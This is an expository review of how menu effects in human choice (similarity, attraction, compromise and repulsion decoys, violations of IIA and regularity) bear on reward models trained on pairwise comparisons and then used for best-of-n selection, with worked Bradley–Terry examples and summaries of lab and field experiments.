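# Menu-dependent preferences and the gap between pairwise reward training and best-of-n selection

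## What does a reward model trained on pairs assume about larger sets?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. Developers therefore ask people to compare answers two at a time and fit the model to those people's choices. They then often use the model on much larger sets. For example, a chatbot writes sixteen answers to one question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

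Using a reward model trained on pairs to pick the best of sixteen answers works as intended only if someone who prefers answer A to answer B still prefers A when fourteen other answers are available. Economists and psychologists use "menu" for the set of options a person chooses from, and "menu dependence" for cases where adding or removing other options changes the preference between two options or the odds of choosing one over the other. Research on human choice has found many such cases.

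### From comparisons to scores

Training starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and imitate example answers. The next step uses comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One chatbot replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that reply. The training record contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, with no grade for either. Developers like this format because relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes.

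To turn such records into scores, developers mostly use a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Most preference training of language models relies on it, according to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

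Under this rule, the log-odds of A being preferred to B equal the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine how good an answer is in absolute terms.

The network learns by lowering a penalty, the loss, on each recorded choice:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A gives a full method with a warning about hot water and scores 1.0; answer B gives the method in two lines and scores 0.6. The gap of 0.4 implies a 60% chance that a person prefers A. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.51. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 0.91, and training adjusts the network more strongly, in B's favour. If a hundred people judged this pair and sixty chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of log(60/40), which is about 0.4.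 The gap therefore depends on the size of the majority as well as on which answer the majority prefers.

In practice, developers typically compare each answer only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. N answers then come with only N/2 comparisons, far too few to rate each answer from its own comparisons alone. The method still works because the network computes the score from the text, so a vote on one answer also changes the scores of similar answers. In the standard design, as Lambert describes it, a small extra layer on a language model converts the model's final internal state into a single number. This design is a pointwise scorer, meaning that it processes one candidate at a time, so the other candidates cannot affect a candidate's score.

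### From two options to many

The procedure with the sixteen answers is called best-of-n. A language model samples n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, and Liu and colleagues describe the reward model in this role as a reranker. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call the method widely used, and Lambert reports that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query. Developers also use the same scoring step in training. In rejection sampling, they fine-tune the language model on the top-scoring answers, and successful versions have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

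The Bradley–Terry formula covers two options and is silent on sixteen. Its usual extension to a menu S of any size is the softmax of the scores:

P(A | S) = exp r(A) / (sum of exp r(j) over every option j in S).

When S has two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the rule an axiomatic basis in 1959. In his version, each option has a positive strength, and its share is its strength divided by the total. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) notes that the multinomial logit model economists use has the same form.

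Both formulas follow from one model of how people choose. In the version in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a chooser perceives each option's score plus a random amount and takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, then choices from pairs obey Bradley–Terry and choices from larger menus obey the softmax. Sun and colleagues interpret the random amount as the annotator's personal bias towards an answer. They also show that if the difference between two biases follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the result is a rival model of pairs, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Its predictions for pairs are close to Bradley–Terry's, but it does not lead to the softmax for three options, so good predictions on pairs do not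 establish the softmax. Independence is the most doubtful assumption when the options are texts, because a reader who is biased towards one answer will probably be biased towards a near-copy too.

The softmax has a consequence that takes two lines to derive. Divide the share of A by the share of B in the same menu S, and the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = exp r(A) / exp r(B)
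= exp(r(A) − r(B)).

No other member of S appears in the result. This is Luce's condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the ratio of two options' choice probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both.

If the jumper example also includes an answer C, which sends the user to a dry cleaner and scores 0, the exponentials of the three scores (1.0, 0.6 and 0) are 2.72, 1.82 and 1, which sum to 5.54. The softmax shares are 49% for A, 33% for B and 18% for C. A has dropped from 60% and B from 40%, but the ratio between them is unchanged. C takes 18% of A's voters and 18% of B's, regardless of which of the two answers it resembles more.

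The Bradley–Terry model assumes that log-odds add along a chain, which votes between two answers can test. In the example, A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.6, so A must lead C by 1.0, which means 73% of the votes between them. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this product rule from Luce's axiom, which also requires that the odds of A over B do not depend on what else is on the menu. Pairwise votes cannot test this further requirement, because every menu in the data has two members. A reward model could therefore predict pairwise votes perfectly and still be wrong about what people choose from three answers.

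This also explains why the standard recipe can rely on the assumption for years without visible harm. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that people's preferences for text violate IIA, but that the flaw "is not pronounced" when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train a language model against it. They worry about changes to the recipe, such as asking annotators to choose from longer lists. Best-of-n instead keeps the training data the same and enlarges the set only when the reward model is used.

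### Shifted odds and reversed order

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with IIA using a guess at someone's favourite pet. Half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, so "dog" and "cat" each get 50%. If "feline" is added with the same score, the softmax gives each word a third, and the share for "dog" falls even though "feline" is only a synonym for "cat". It would be more sensible for "dog" to keep its half and for "cat" and "feline" to get a quarter each. The economist Gérard Debreu made the same objection in 1960, soon after the axiom was introduced, with an example about two recordings of one piece of music that Bakshi and colleagues recount.

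In the sensible version, the ratio of "dog" to "cat" goes from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. This change doesn't look irrational, and it still satisfies a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing option. In symbols, P(A | S with C added) ≤ P(A | S). *Do You Have My Size In Stock?* (2026) reports that researchers commonly view regularity as the weakest form of rational choice, and that most standard choice models satisfy it. The softmax does too, because a new option only enlarges the denominator. Real choosers sometimes violate regularity, as in the attraction effect, where adding an option that is worse than the target, but not clearly worse than its competitor, raises the target's share.

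Best-of-n picks the answer with the highest score and never calculates shares, so neither IIA nor regularity is quite the right test for it. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the same answer on top. For example, doubling the three scores to 2.0, 1.2 and 0 raises the model's prediction for A over B from 60% to 69%, but best-of-n still returns A. Sriraman and Block build on this invariance, as do Sun and colleagues. Menu dependence can therefore shift the odds between two answers and leave the same one ahead, or it can reverse their order.

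The table gives invented shares for the menu of A, B and C. Every row uses the pairwise votes from the example, in which A beats B by 60 to 40 and C by 73 to 27, and B beats C by 65 to 35. Best-of-n returns A in every row.

| Shares of A, B, C (%) | Odds of A to B | Regularity | Most chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 33, 18 (softmax) | 60:40 | holds | A |
| 43, 38, 19 | 53:47 | holds | A |
| 66, 20, 14 | 77:23 | fails, A rises from 60 to 66 | A |
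| 36, 39, 25 | 48:52 | holds | B |
| 35, 50, 15 | 41:59 | fails, B rises from 40 to 50 | B |

IIA fails in every row but the top one, yet the best-of-n pick differs from the most popular choice only where B overtakes A. Regularity is a poor guide to where that happens. People violate it at shares of 66, 20 and 14, where best-of-n still picks the most popular option, and satisfy it at shares of 36, 39 and 25, where B overtakes A. A regularity violation and a reversal can also occur together. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) treats the attraction effect as a reversal in which the target overtakes its competitor.

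Best-of-n therefore requires a weaker condition on people's choices than IIA. Order independence, a condition from the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, would be enough. Under it, an option that is ahead of another in one menu is ahead of it in every menu containing both. Even that is more than necessary, because only the top place matters. If the eleventh and twelfth of sixteen answers swap places when people see the full set, the user still gets the same answer.

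Shifted odds matter more in reinforcement learning, the other main use of a reward model, because the size of the gap between scores affects the result. The solution to the usual training objective, as given by Liu and colleagues, multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here τ sets how strongly training holds the language model to its earlier behaviour. At τ = 1, a gap of 0.4 raises the odds of A against B by a factor of about 1.5. If people facing a fuller menu would split 53 to 47 between A and B, the matching factor is about 1.1.

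A reward model can pick badly from a large set because of ordinary ranking errors, even when people's preferences don't depend on the menu. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on both pairs and best-of-n selection, and describes selection as the stricter test because a single ranking error fails the whole item. Even with stable preferences, a reward model that ranks the right answer above any given rival 95% of the time, with independent errors, will rank it above fifteen rivals at once only 46% of the time.

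### What "the best of n" could mean

So far "the right pick" has meant the answer that people would choose most often from the whole menu. A developer might want either of two other things from best-of-n: the answer that most people prefer when they compare it with each of the others, or the answer that most helps the user, who will see only that answer.

If the softmax describes people's choices correctly, the option with the highest score has the largest share of any menu and wins a majority against every rival, so the menu favourite is also the pairwise winner. The two differ when adding a third option reverses the order of the first two. For example, suppose a majority prefers A to B and A to C, but A, B and C get 36, 39 and 25 percent of choices when all three are offered. B is then the menu favourite, but best-of-n returns A, as one would expect of a model that learned from pairs. Whether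 this is an error depends on whether the target is the menu favourite or the pairwise winner. The pairwise target has its own problem, because majorities can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can represent that.

Researchers often choose a pairwise target for evaluation without much discussion. Sriraman and Block judge best-of-n by its win rate, the chance that the returned answer beats a single fresh answer from the same language model, with ties counting half. They prefer this measure to the average "true reward" used in earlier theory because annotators supply only comparisons. They argue that this makes it unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the order it implies.

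The user with the stained jumper does not compare responses. They need instructions that remove the wine without damaging the wool, and perhaps ones short enough to follow at the sink. The warning about hot water may have won A votes because annotators saw it beside B, which had no such warning. A user who sees only B will not notice the omission, but could still shrink the jumper by using hot water.

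## How do people's choices change when an option is added?

Experiments on menu dependence usually start with two products, each better than the other on one attribute, such as price or quality. The researcher then adds a third product and measures how the share of people choosing each of the first two changes. The results most relevant to best-of-n are those where the third product reverses which of the first two more people choose.

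Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, offered students a choice of beers. The cheap beer cost $1.80 for a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100. The good beer cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. The table lists three beers that a researcher could add to these two. Only the added beer priced at $1.80 comes from the experiment.

| Added beer | Position | Expected result | IIA | Regularity |
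|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.65, quality 71 | close to the good beer | similarity effect: it takes most of its share from the good beer | fails | holds |
| $1.80, quality 40 | same price as the cheap beer, lower quality | attraction effect: the cheap beer's share rises | fails | fails |
| $1.00, quality 30 | makes the cheap beer the middle one | compromise effect: the cheap beer gains on the good beer | fails | can hold or fail |

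### Similarity

Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom with the example of a record buyer who chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over one of Beethoven's eighth symphony three times out of five. The shop then adds a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and the buyer likes the two Beethoven recordings equally. Under IIA, the odds of Debussy to each Beethoven recording stay at 3:2, so the three shares must be in the ratio 3:2:2. Debussy's share falls from 60% to 43%, and the buyer now chooses Beethoven more often than Debussy, despite preferring Debussy. More plausibly, Debussy keeps its 60% and the Beethoven recordings get 20% each. Later writers moved the example to commuting, where a car, a blue bus and a red bus play the same roles as "dog", "cat" and "feline" in the pet example.

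The similarity effect can change which option is most popular without breaking regularity. If the buyer chooses Beethoven over Debussy 60% of the time, two recordings of the symphony might get 30% each, leaving Debussy the most chosen record at 40%. A reward model trained on pairs would still pick a Beethoven recording, which few people would call a mistake.

Amos Tversky tested the idea in 1972. His participants chose repeatedly among gambles that differed in chance of winning and prize size, and among college applicants who differed in intelligence and motivation. An added option took more than its proportional share from the option it resembled. But Luce's rule predicted choices well when participants judged which square held the most dots. Tversky proposed that people pick a feature they want, discard every option that lacks it, and repeat until one option is left. Two similar options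 tend to survive or drop out together, so they mostly compete with each other.

Tversky's theory satisfies regularity, as did the data at the time. Huber and colleagues cite a 1963 study of gambles in which people's choices violated Luce's rule of proportional shares but satisfied regularity. They also quote Luce's 1977 statement that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not refuted.

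### Attraction

The beer experiment was an attempt to refute it. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40 is a decoy. The cheap beer dominates it, but the good beer doesn't, because the good beer costs more. The cheap beer is called the target and the good beer the competitor. A sensible shopper would ignore the decoy. Of the choices that the researchers later repeated without decoys, only 2% had originally gone to the decoy.

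The 153 business students also chose among cars, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film. The researchers placed decoys beside different target products for different groups and compared the results with choices from the same pair without a decoy. A decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%.

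Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The effect was much smaller when each student's two sets of choices were compared. They chose the target 56% of the time with a decoy and 53% without. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 69 went to the target when the decoy was present and 40 when it was absent, so much of the switching was ordinary inconsistency. Huber and colleagues suspect that the students remembered and repeated their first answers, which would hide part of the effect.

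Simonson (1989) repeated the test with 372 students in *Choice Based on Reasons*. In two of the results, adding a decoy shifted the odds between the original options, but it reversed their order in only one. Between two beers, 31% chose the cheaper one. When a decoy that was worse than the cheaper beer was added, that beer's share rose to 43%, which violates regularity, but the better beer still led with 55%. Between two cars, 39% chose the one with the smoother ride and 61% the one that used less fuel. When a third car, slightly worse than the smooth one, was added, 62% chose the smooth car and 33% the economical one. A selector that followed the pairwise vote would therefore pick the beer that most people chose from the larger menu, but not the car.

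The added option doesn't have to be strictly dominated either. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky gave people pictures and descriptions of five microwave ovens from a shop catalogue, then asked them to choose from two or three of the ovens. When the menu was an Emerson and a Panasonic, both at 35% off, 57% chose the Emerson and 43% the Panasonic. When the menu also included a larger Panasonic at 10% off, 60% chose the first Panasonic and 27% the Emerson. Participants had already looked at all five ovens, so they could not have learned anything new about the market from seeing the third on the menu. However, each menu had only 60 participants, and the rise in the first Panasonic's share was only just significant on a one-sided test.

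### Compromise

Theorists had imagined exceptions to regularity before anyone found one. Huber and colleagues describe an example from a 1974 paper about a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish makes this diner more likely to order the one that was previously the most expensive. Simonson's compromise effect requires only a tendency to favour the middle option, not a rule like the diner's.

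Simonson used five calculators, ranging from one with 8 functions and a 1% risk of repair to one with 40 functions and a 9% risk. Each student chose from three adjacent calculators in this range. When the calculator with 16 functions was the middle option, 48% of students chose it, compared with 26% when it was at one end. Across eleven such comparisons in five product categories, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the differences were significant.

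Simonson's calculator experiment cannot test regularity, because it compared two menus of three options instead of adding an option to a pair. An added extreme option makes its neighbour a compromise but also takes some of the neighbour's buyers, and either effect could be larger. Simonson therefore predicted only that the neighbour's share would rise relative to that of the option at the far end, which would violate IIA but not necessarily regularity.

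Simonson described some options as unavailable so that they couldn't take buyers from the others. Showing an unavailable battery still changed which of two available batteries most people chose. One available battery lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the unavailable battery had 10 hours and no risk, people chose the 12-hour battery by 66 to 34. When it had 16 hours and a 6% risk, they chose the 14-hour battery by 60 to 40.

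### Why a third option matters

Simonson proposes that people who cannot decide look for a reason they could defend. The target's advantage over the decoy is such a reason because it doesn't depend on which attribute someone values more. To test this, Simonson promised some students confidentiality and told the others that a booklet would list their choices by name for the class to evaluate. Expecting evaluation strengthened the attraction effect, widening the gap between an option's share with its own decoy and its share with the rival's decoy by about 17 points. For the compromise effect, the difference between the groups was 2.6 points and not significant.

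Another hundred students predicted how classmates would react to each choice. They thought that choosing a dominating option would be easier to justify and less likely to draw criticism. They expected middle options to draw less criticism too, but to be no easier to justify, and some called people who habitually choose them "wishy washy". A few participants in a further study thought aloud. One picked the nearest supermarket because distance mattered most, then switched to one of the other two after noticing that it was closer than the third and had more variety.

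The need to justify a choice can't be the whole explanation, since the effects also appeared in the confidential group. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lists studies that found the attraction effect in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which don't have to justify their choices to others.

A second account is based on how people compare options. Of the three pairs of beers, the cheap beer and the decoy are the easiest to compare. In a model that Hasan and colleagues describe, an option's appeal is a weighted sum of its comparisons with each rival, and comparisons between similar options get more weight. The cheap beer's easy win over the decoy therefore gets a large weight, while the good beer has no similar option to beat. Their own experiment found a robust attraction effect whose strength varied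 with the order of the options on the screen, which would make sense if people mainly compare neighbours. The strength also varied with whether the options were described in numbers or graphs, but arranging the table to make attribute-by-attribute comparison easier made no difference.

Simonson and Tversky add that people judge a trade-off against trade-offs they have seen before. In one experiment, participants first chose between computers on which extra memory was either expensive or cheap. Everyone then chose from the same new pairs, which did not include the earlier computers. Those who had seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had seen cheap memory. They suggest that the compromise effect occurs because people weigh a disadvantage relative to another option more heavily than an equal advantage. This favors the middle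 option because it has only small disadvantages, while an extreme option has one large one.

### A map of the three effects

All these experiments tried the third option in only a few positions. Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested a full grid of positions in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*. Participants first guessed the monthly rents of 250 houses from photographs, which showed how good each person thought each house was. They then looked for the best deal among three houses at new rents. One was modest and cheap, one was better and more expensive, and the third had any of a hundred combinations of price and quality, including some that made it clearly the best deal. Participants also named a second choice, so the researchers could see which of the two main houses they preferred even when they chose the third. They earned a bonus for choices that matched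 their own earlier guesses.

Among the 189 people in the analysis, there were clear attraction and compromise effects of about 3 to 5 points. The average similarity effect was not distinguishable from zero. Participants preferred the more expensive of the two main houses about 70% of the time, so shifts of this size did not change which house was preferred overall. The map also showed a mirror image of the attraction effect, in which adding a third house that dominated the cheaper one made people favour the more expensive one more.

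A single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variation in the map. People with a strong attraction effect usually had a strong compromise effect too, and a weak or reversed similarity effect. Only 22% of people showed all three effects in the textbook direction. Dumbalska and colleagues explain this with the single principle that people value each attribute relative to the other options in the menu, which pushes its value away from the menu's average.

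In their model, an attribute score x has the value

v = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)/s)),

where m is the average score on that attribute across the menu, if one leaves out a constant for bias, and s sets how gradual the curve is. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at the average. Suppose the cheap house scores 7 for price and 3 for quality, the expensive house scores 3 and 7, and s is 2. With only these two houses, both averages are 5 and each house has a total value of 1.00. A decoy that scores 7 for price and 1 for quality lowers the average quality to 3.7 and raises the average price score to 5.7. The cheap house now totals 1.08 and the expensive one 1.05.

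The cheap house gains more because its quality moves from well below average to just below average, on the steep part of the curve, which adds 0.15. The expensive house's quality was already above average and moves further up to where the curve flattens, which adds only 0.11. Both lose a little on price. Without the curve, the decoy would not change the gap between the houses, because subtracting a new average changes both by the same amount.

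The other two effects appear in the model when the steepest point is not exactly at the average, or when a person treats the two attributes differently. This implies that people with a large compromise effect should also show more attraction than its mirror image, and the data showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.57. The experiment supports relative valuation in general more than it supports this exact formula or any other version. A model that compares options pair by pair fitted the choices about equally well, and the experiment could not test models of how a decision unfolds over time.

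### Shops and subscriptions

Most early participants chose between imaginary products, each described by two numbers, with no money at stake. Critics doubt that the attraction effect occurs when options are less abstract, and some attempts to reproduce it with pictures or words have failed.

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a UK grocery chain. Using quality ratings from the app Vivino, they picked twenty pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other was rated higher. Nobody had recorded what was on the shelves, so they assumed that wines sold in the same shop on the same day had been on offer together. Menus of 5 to 20 wines have no single decoy, so they checked whether one wine of the pair beat the average of all the others on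 both price and rating.

When neither the cheaper wine nor the better-rated one beat the average, shoppers split evenly between the two. When the cheaper wine did, the log-odds of choosing it rose by 0.08, which turns an even split into about 52 to 48. When the better-rated wine did, the split was about 51 to 49 in its favour. Devine and colleagues summarise the shift as roughly 1%. The shift was larger when a wine dominated a greater proportion of the others, and close to zero among people who bought wine often.

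The analysis counted only purchases of the two wines in a pair, so it tests IIA and cannot show a violation of regularity. It is also observational, and a similar pattern could arise if a shop's range depends on its customers, although the researchers controlled for the size and average quality of the menus. On the other hand, the records leave out wines that nobody bought, which may have been the clearest decoys.

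Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, ran a randomised experiment on a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They e-mailed a random group of artists who had two plans and encouraged them to add a decoy. An artist with plans at 300 and 500 yen, for example, might add one at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. Only 4.4% of the artists who got the e-mail added a decoy, against 0.9% of those who didn't get it. The researchers used this difference to estimate the effect of a decoy for the artists whom the e-mail persuaded to add one.

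They conclude that decoys significantly boost sales. But across all 3,952 artists, the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and it was significant only for the middle half of artists by earlier sales. The size of the effect is also unusable, because the paper reports a 5.7% increase based on a coefficient of 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which would literally mean sales about 300 times as high.

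The extra sales came from more subscribers, with no significant rise in what each one paid. The attraction effect would instead lead people to buy the 500-yen plan when they would otherwise have bought the 300-yen plan. Two results give some evidence of this switch too. In the middle half of artists, new subscribers' average payment across the two original plans rose, but the rise was only just significant (p = 0.049). In a separate comparison without randomisation, new subscribers who saw a decoy had 1.7 times the odds of choosing the more expensive of the two original plans. This difference was smaller for people who paid several artists, much as it was for frequent wine buyers.

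The subscription site resembles the laboratory much more than the supermarket does. A fan sees two or three plans with their prices and rewards, and can easily see that one costs twice as much for the same thing. A wine shopper faces up to twenty bottles and may not know how other people rate any of them. The outcomes also differ. Devine and colleagues measured how buyers divided between two wines, while the fan site's sales figures also include people who would otherwise have bought nothing. Huber and colleagues had expected dominated options to matter less in larger and more complex menus because they would be harder to spot. The small shift in the wine data fits that expectation, but the two field studies differ in too many other ways to show that menu size caused it.

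## Do these effects appear when the options are texts?

Anyone can see at a glance which of two beers is worse when each has only a price and a rating, but comparing two chatbot answers requires reading both. Researchers have argued since 2014 about whether decoys still influence choices when the options are richer than a pair of numbers, and few of their experiments have used texts.

### Numbers, pictures and words

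*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 38 studies, most of them with options that people could see, touch or taste. In one, people tried cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, and some also got a cup of grape at half strength. The weak grape drink was plainly worse than the normal one, but it did not make normal grape more popular. Normal grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that just missed significance. The attraction effect was never significant in the 27 studies where people could perceive at least one attribute directly. It was significant in four of the five cases that used only numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with a picture or a description.

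Two studies also tested the same options in two formats. In one, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, with a 28% chance of winning $30 as the decoy. Some saw the chances as percentages and others as the shaded part of a wheel. In the other, 240 people chose between a good television at $503 and a mediocre one at $350, with a poor one at $339 as the decoy. They saw either a rating of the picture quality or a photo of the picture.

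| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Most chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | percentages | 21% | 37% | stays the same |
| Gambles | shaded wheel | 34% | 35% | stays the same |
| Televisions | ratings | 33% | 57% | changes to the target |
| Televisions | photos | 53% | 35% | changes to the competitor |

The drop in the last row was not quite significant, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the study with about 4,000 web users. The attraction effect with ratings appeared again after they accounted for people who seemed to be clicking at random.

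The test closest to a choice between texts used products with written descriptions. A 1987 experiment had found an attraction effect when such descriptions appeared alongside numerical ratings. Frederick and colleagues replicated this with the original materials, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ratings. They also repeated five published studies that had found the effect with more natural options, including two by Simonson and Tversky, and could not reproduce any of the results.

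Numbers might matter partly because they let people calculate what an improvement costs. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and another does 35 and costs $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. If a third car does 36 and costs $42,000, the next mile per gallon costs $7,000, which makes the second car look like a bargain. People can't do this calculation for the flavour of a drink or the clarity of an explanation.

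In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried to produce the attraction effect 91 times, using 73 sets of options from 23 product classes. They succeeded 11 times, significantly less often than expected for studies of that size if the effect were robust. When meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures distinguished the options, they found the effect no more often than expected by chance.

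### Did people see that the decoy was worse?

Huber, Payne and Puto, who ran the original beer experiment, replied in 2014 with a list of conditions that can hide the effect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) gives four: people may already strongly prefer one of the two main options, not notice that the target dominates the decoy, differ in how they weight the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy itself. Simonson argued similarly in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that other considerations usually matter more than a decoy, so it is unsurprising when the effect disappears because they are strong or because people are unlikely to perceive the dominance. He maintained that properly designed studies often find the effect, especially when price is one of the attributes, and that most of Yang and Lynn's studies did not seem to test it properly.

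These objections fit some of the failures. In one of Frederick and colleagues' studies, the target was Tropicana orange juice at $3.95 and the decoy was store-brand juice at $3.75. The target did not dominate the decoy because the decoy was cheaper, and 13% of people chose the decoy. In another study, the decoy was a hotel room with slightly worse decor than the target at the same price. Again, 13% chose the decoy, so many people evidently did not think it was worse.

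The objections explain the results with gambles less well. Only one of the 204 people who saw the decoy as a wheel chose it, so its inferiority was obvious. Without the decoy, people who saw wheels split more evenly between the two main gambles than people who saw percentages. People can split evenly and still have strong individual preferences, but there is no evident reason why the wheel would have made those preferences stronger.

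Who is right may not matter much for people choosing among chatbot answers. If the decoy effect is real but requires people to notice that one option dominates another, and readers seldom notice this in prose, decoys will seldom change which answer they choose.

Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020) tested the attraction effect with films in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, their study met all the conditions Huber and colleagues had set, and the effect was still precisely zero. Trendl and colleagues concluded that the effect may be limited to stylised experimental materials.

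The 2025 paper proposes that in such failures people may have found the decoy clearly worse than the competitor too. Researchers often check for dominance one attribute at a time, which can mislead them. Suppose people have to pick the largest rectangle. The target is 10 wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. If we compare width and height separately, only the target dominates the decoy, because the decoy is wider than the competitor. But people judge area, and the decoy's area is 40 while the others' are both 50. If people compare the shapes in pairs and choose the one with the most wins, the target and the competitor each beat the decoy once, so the decoy gives neither an advantage.

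The researchers then designed star-like shapes that made the target's advantage over the decoy much clearer than the competitor's. They found a robust attraction effect with three stars on the screen, but none with rectangles in the same layout. This supports their explanation for shapes. They did not test films or texts, so their account of the film study is only a suggestion.

It would also apply to texts, though. A reader who forms one overall impression of each answer, and likes two of them equally, will rank a bad answer below both. Adding the bad answer can make the reader prefer one of the two only if the reader finds the bad answer easier to compare with that one.

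### Decoys that put people off

Adding a worse version of an option can also make the original less popular, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Frederick and colleagues found one significant case, in which the share of people choosing Volvic spring water over a rival brand fell from 70% to 52% when the menu also included "Duck Fart Spring Water".

Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022), in *The repulsion effect in preferential choice and its relation to perceptual choice*, found repulsion in a tightly controlled task. Their 55 participants chose among three options, each shown as two partly filled bars, in two sessions of 700 trials. In one session the bars stood for the two possible payouts of a lottery, and in the other participants had to find the option with the fullest bars. Repulsion appeared in both sessions, but eye tracking showed that it was weaker when people compared the options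 one attribute at a time. They mostly looked at one whole option before moving to another, which is also the natural way to read answers.

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, offer a rule for when to expect attraction or repulsion. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, they distinguished attributes people perceive as amounts, such as size, from attributes that differ in kind, such as colour or typeface. In one experiment on amounts, people chose between a big and a small bottle of olive oil, both full. When the researchers added a big bottle only partly full, the share choosing the full big bottle rose from 42.5% to 69.9%.

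The effect reversed when the options differed in kind. When people chose between two logos in different typefaces, 55% preferred the one in Futura. When the menu also included a Futura logo with badly spaced letters, only 46% chose the well-spaced Futura logo and 54% chose the other typeface. Only 1.5% of the people who saw the flawed logo picked it, too few to explain the drop. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people see the two similar logos as members of one category, and that the flaw in one lowers their opinion of both. In both the olive oil and logo experiments, the added option changed which option most people chose. A third experiment, with arrow signs, found a repulsion effect of about the same size, but the target was already the less popular option, so the majority choice did not change.

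*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports reversals for consumer products with numerical attributes, so they are not confined to pictures. It also considers products that all score extremely high on one attribute, in which case people may ignore that attribute and decide on the other, where the target is weaker than its competitor. Good chatbots could create similar menus. If every answer to a simple question is accurate, a reader may choose by length or tone alone.

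### Ranking documents by relevance

The closest human evidence on texts comes from research on search engines. To test a search engine, developers need to know which documents are relevant to a query, and they often pay online workers to judge this. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested whether a decoy document changes the workers' judgements.

Workers read a short description of a topic and ranked three documents from most to least relevant. Document A was relevant and document B was not. In one condition, the third document, C, used much the same words as B but scored lower on a standard formula that rates how well a document's words match a query. In the other, the third document, D, was also irrelevant but resembled neither A nor B. Eickhoff assembled 50 sets of documents from each of three collections, which contained web pages, news stories and medical articles.

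Workers ranked B as most relevant 35% of the time when the third document was C and 12% of the time when it was D. A was the most common top choice in both conditions. Its share must therefore have been above 44% with D and no more than 65% with C. The odds of A to B were at least 3.6 to 1 with D but less than 1.9 to 1 with C. This is a large violation of IIA but not a reversal. Like the calculator experiment, this one had no two-option menu, so it cannot test regularity.

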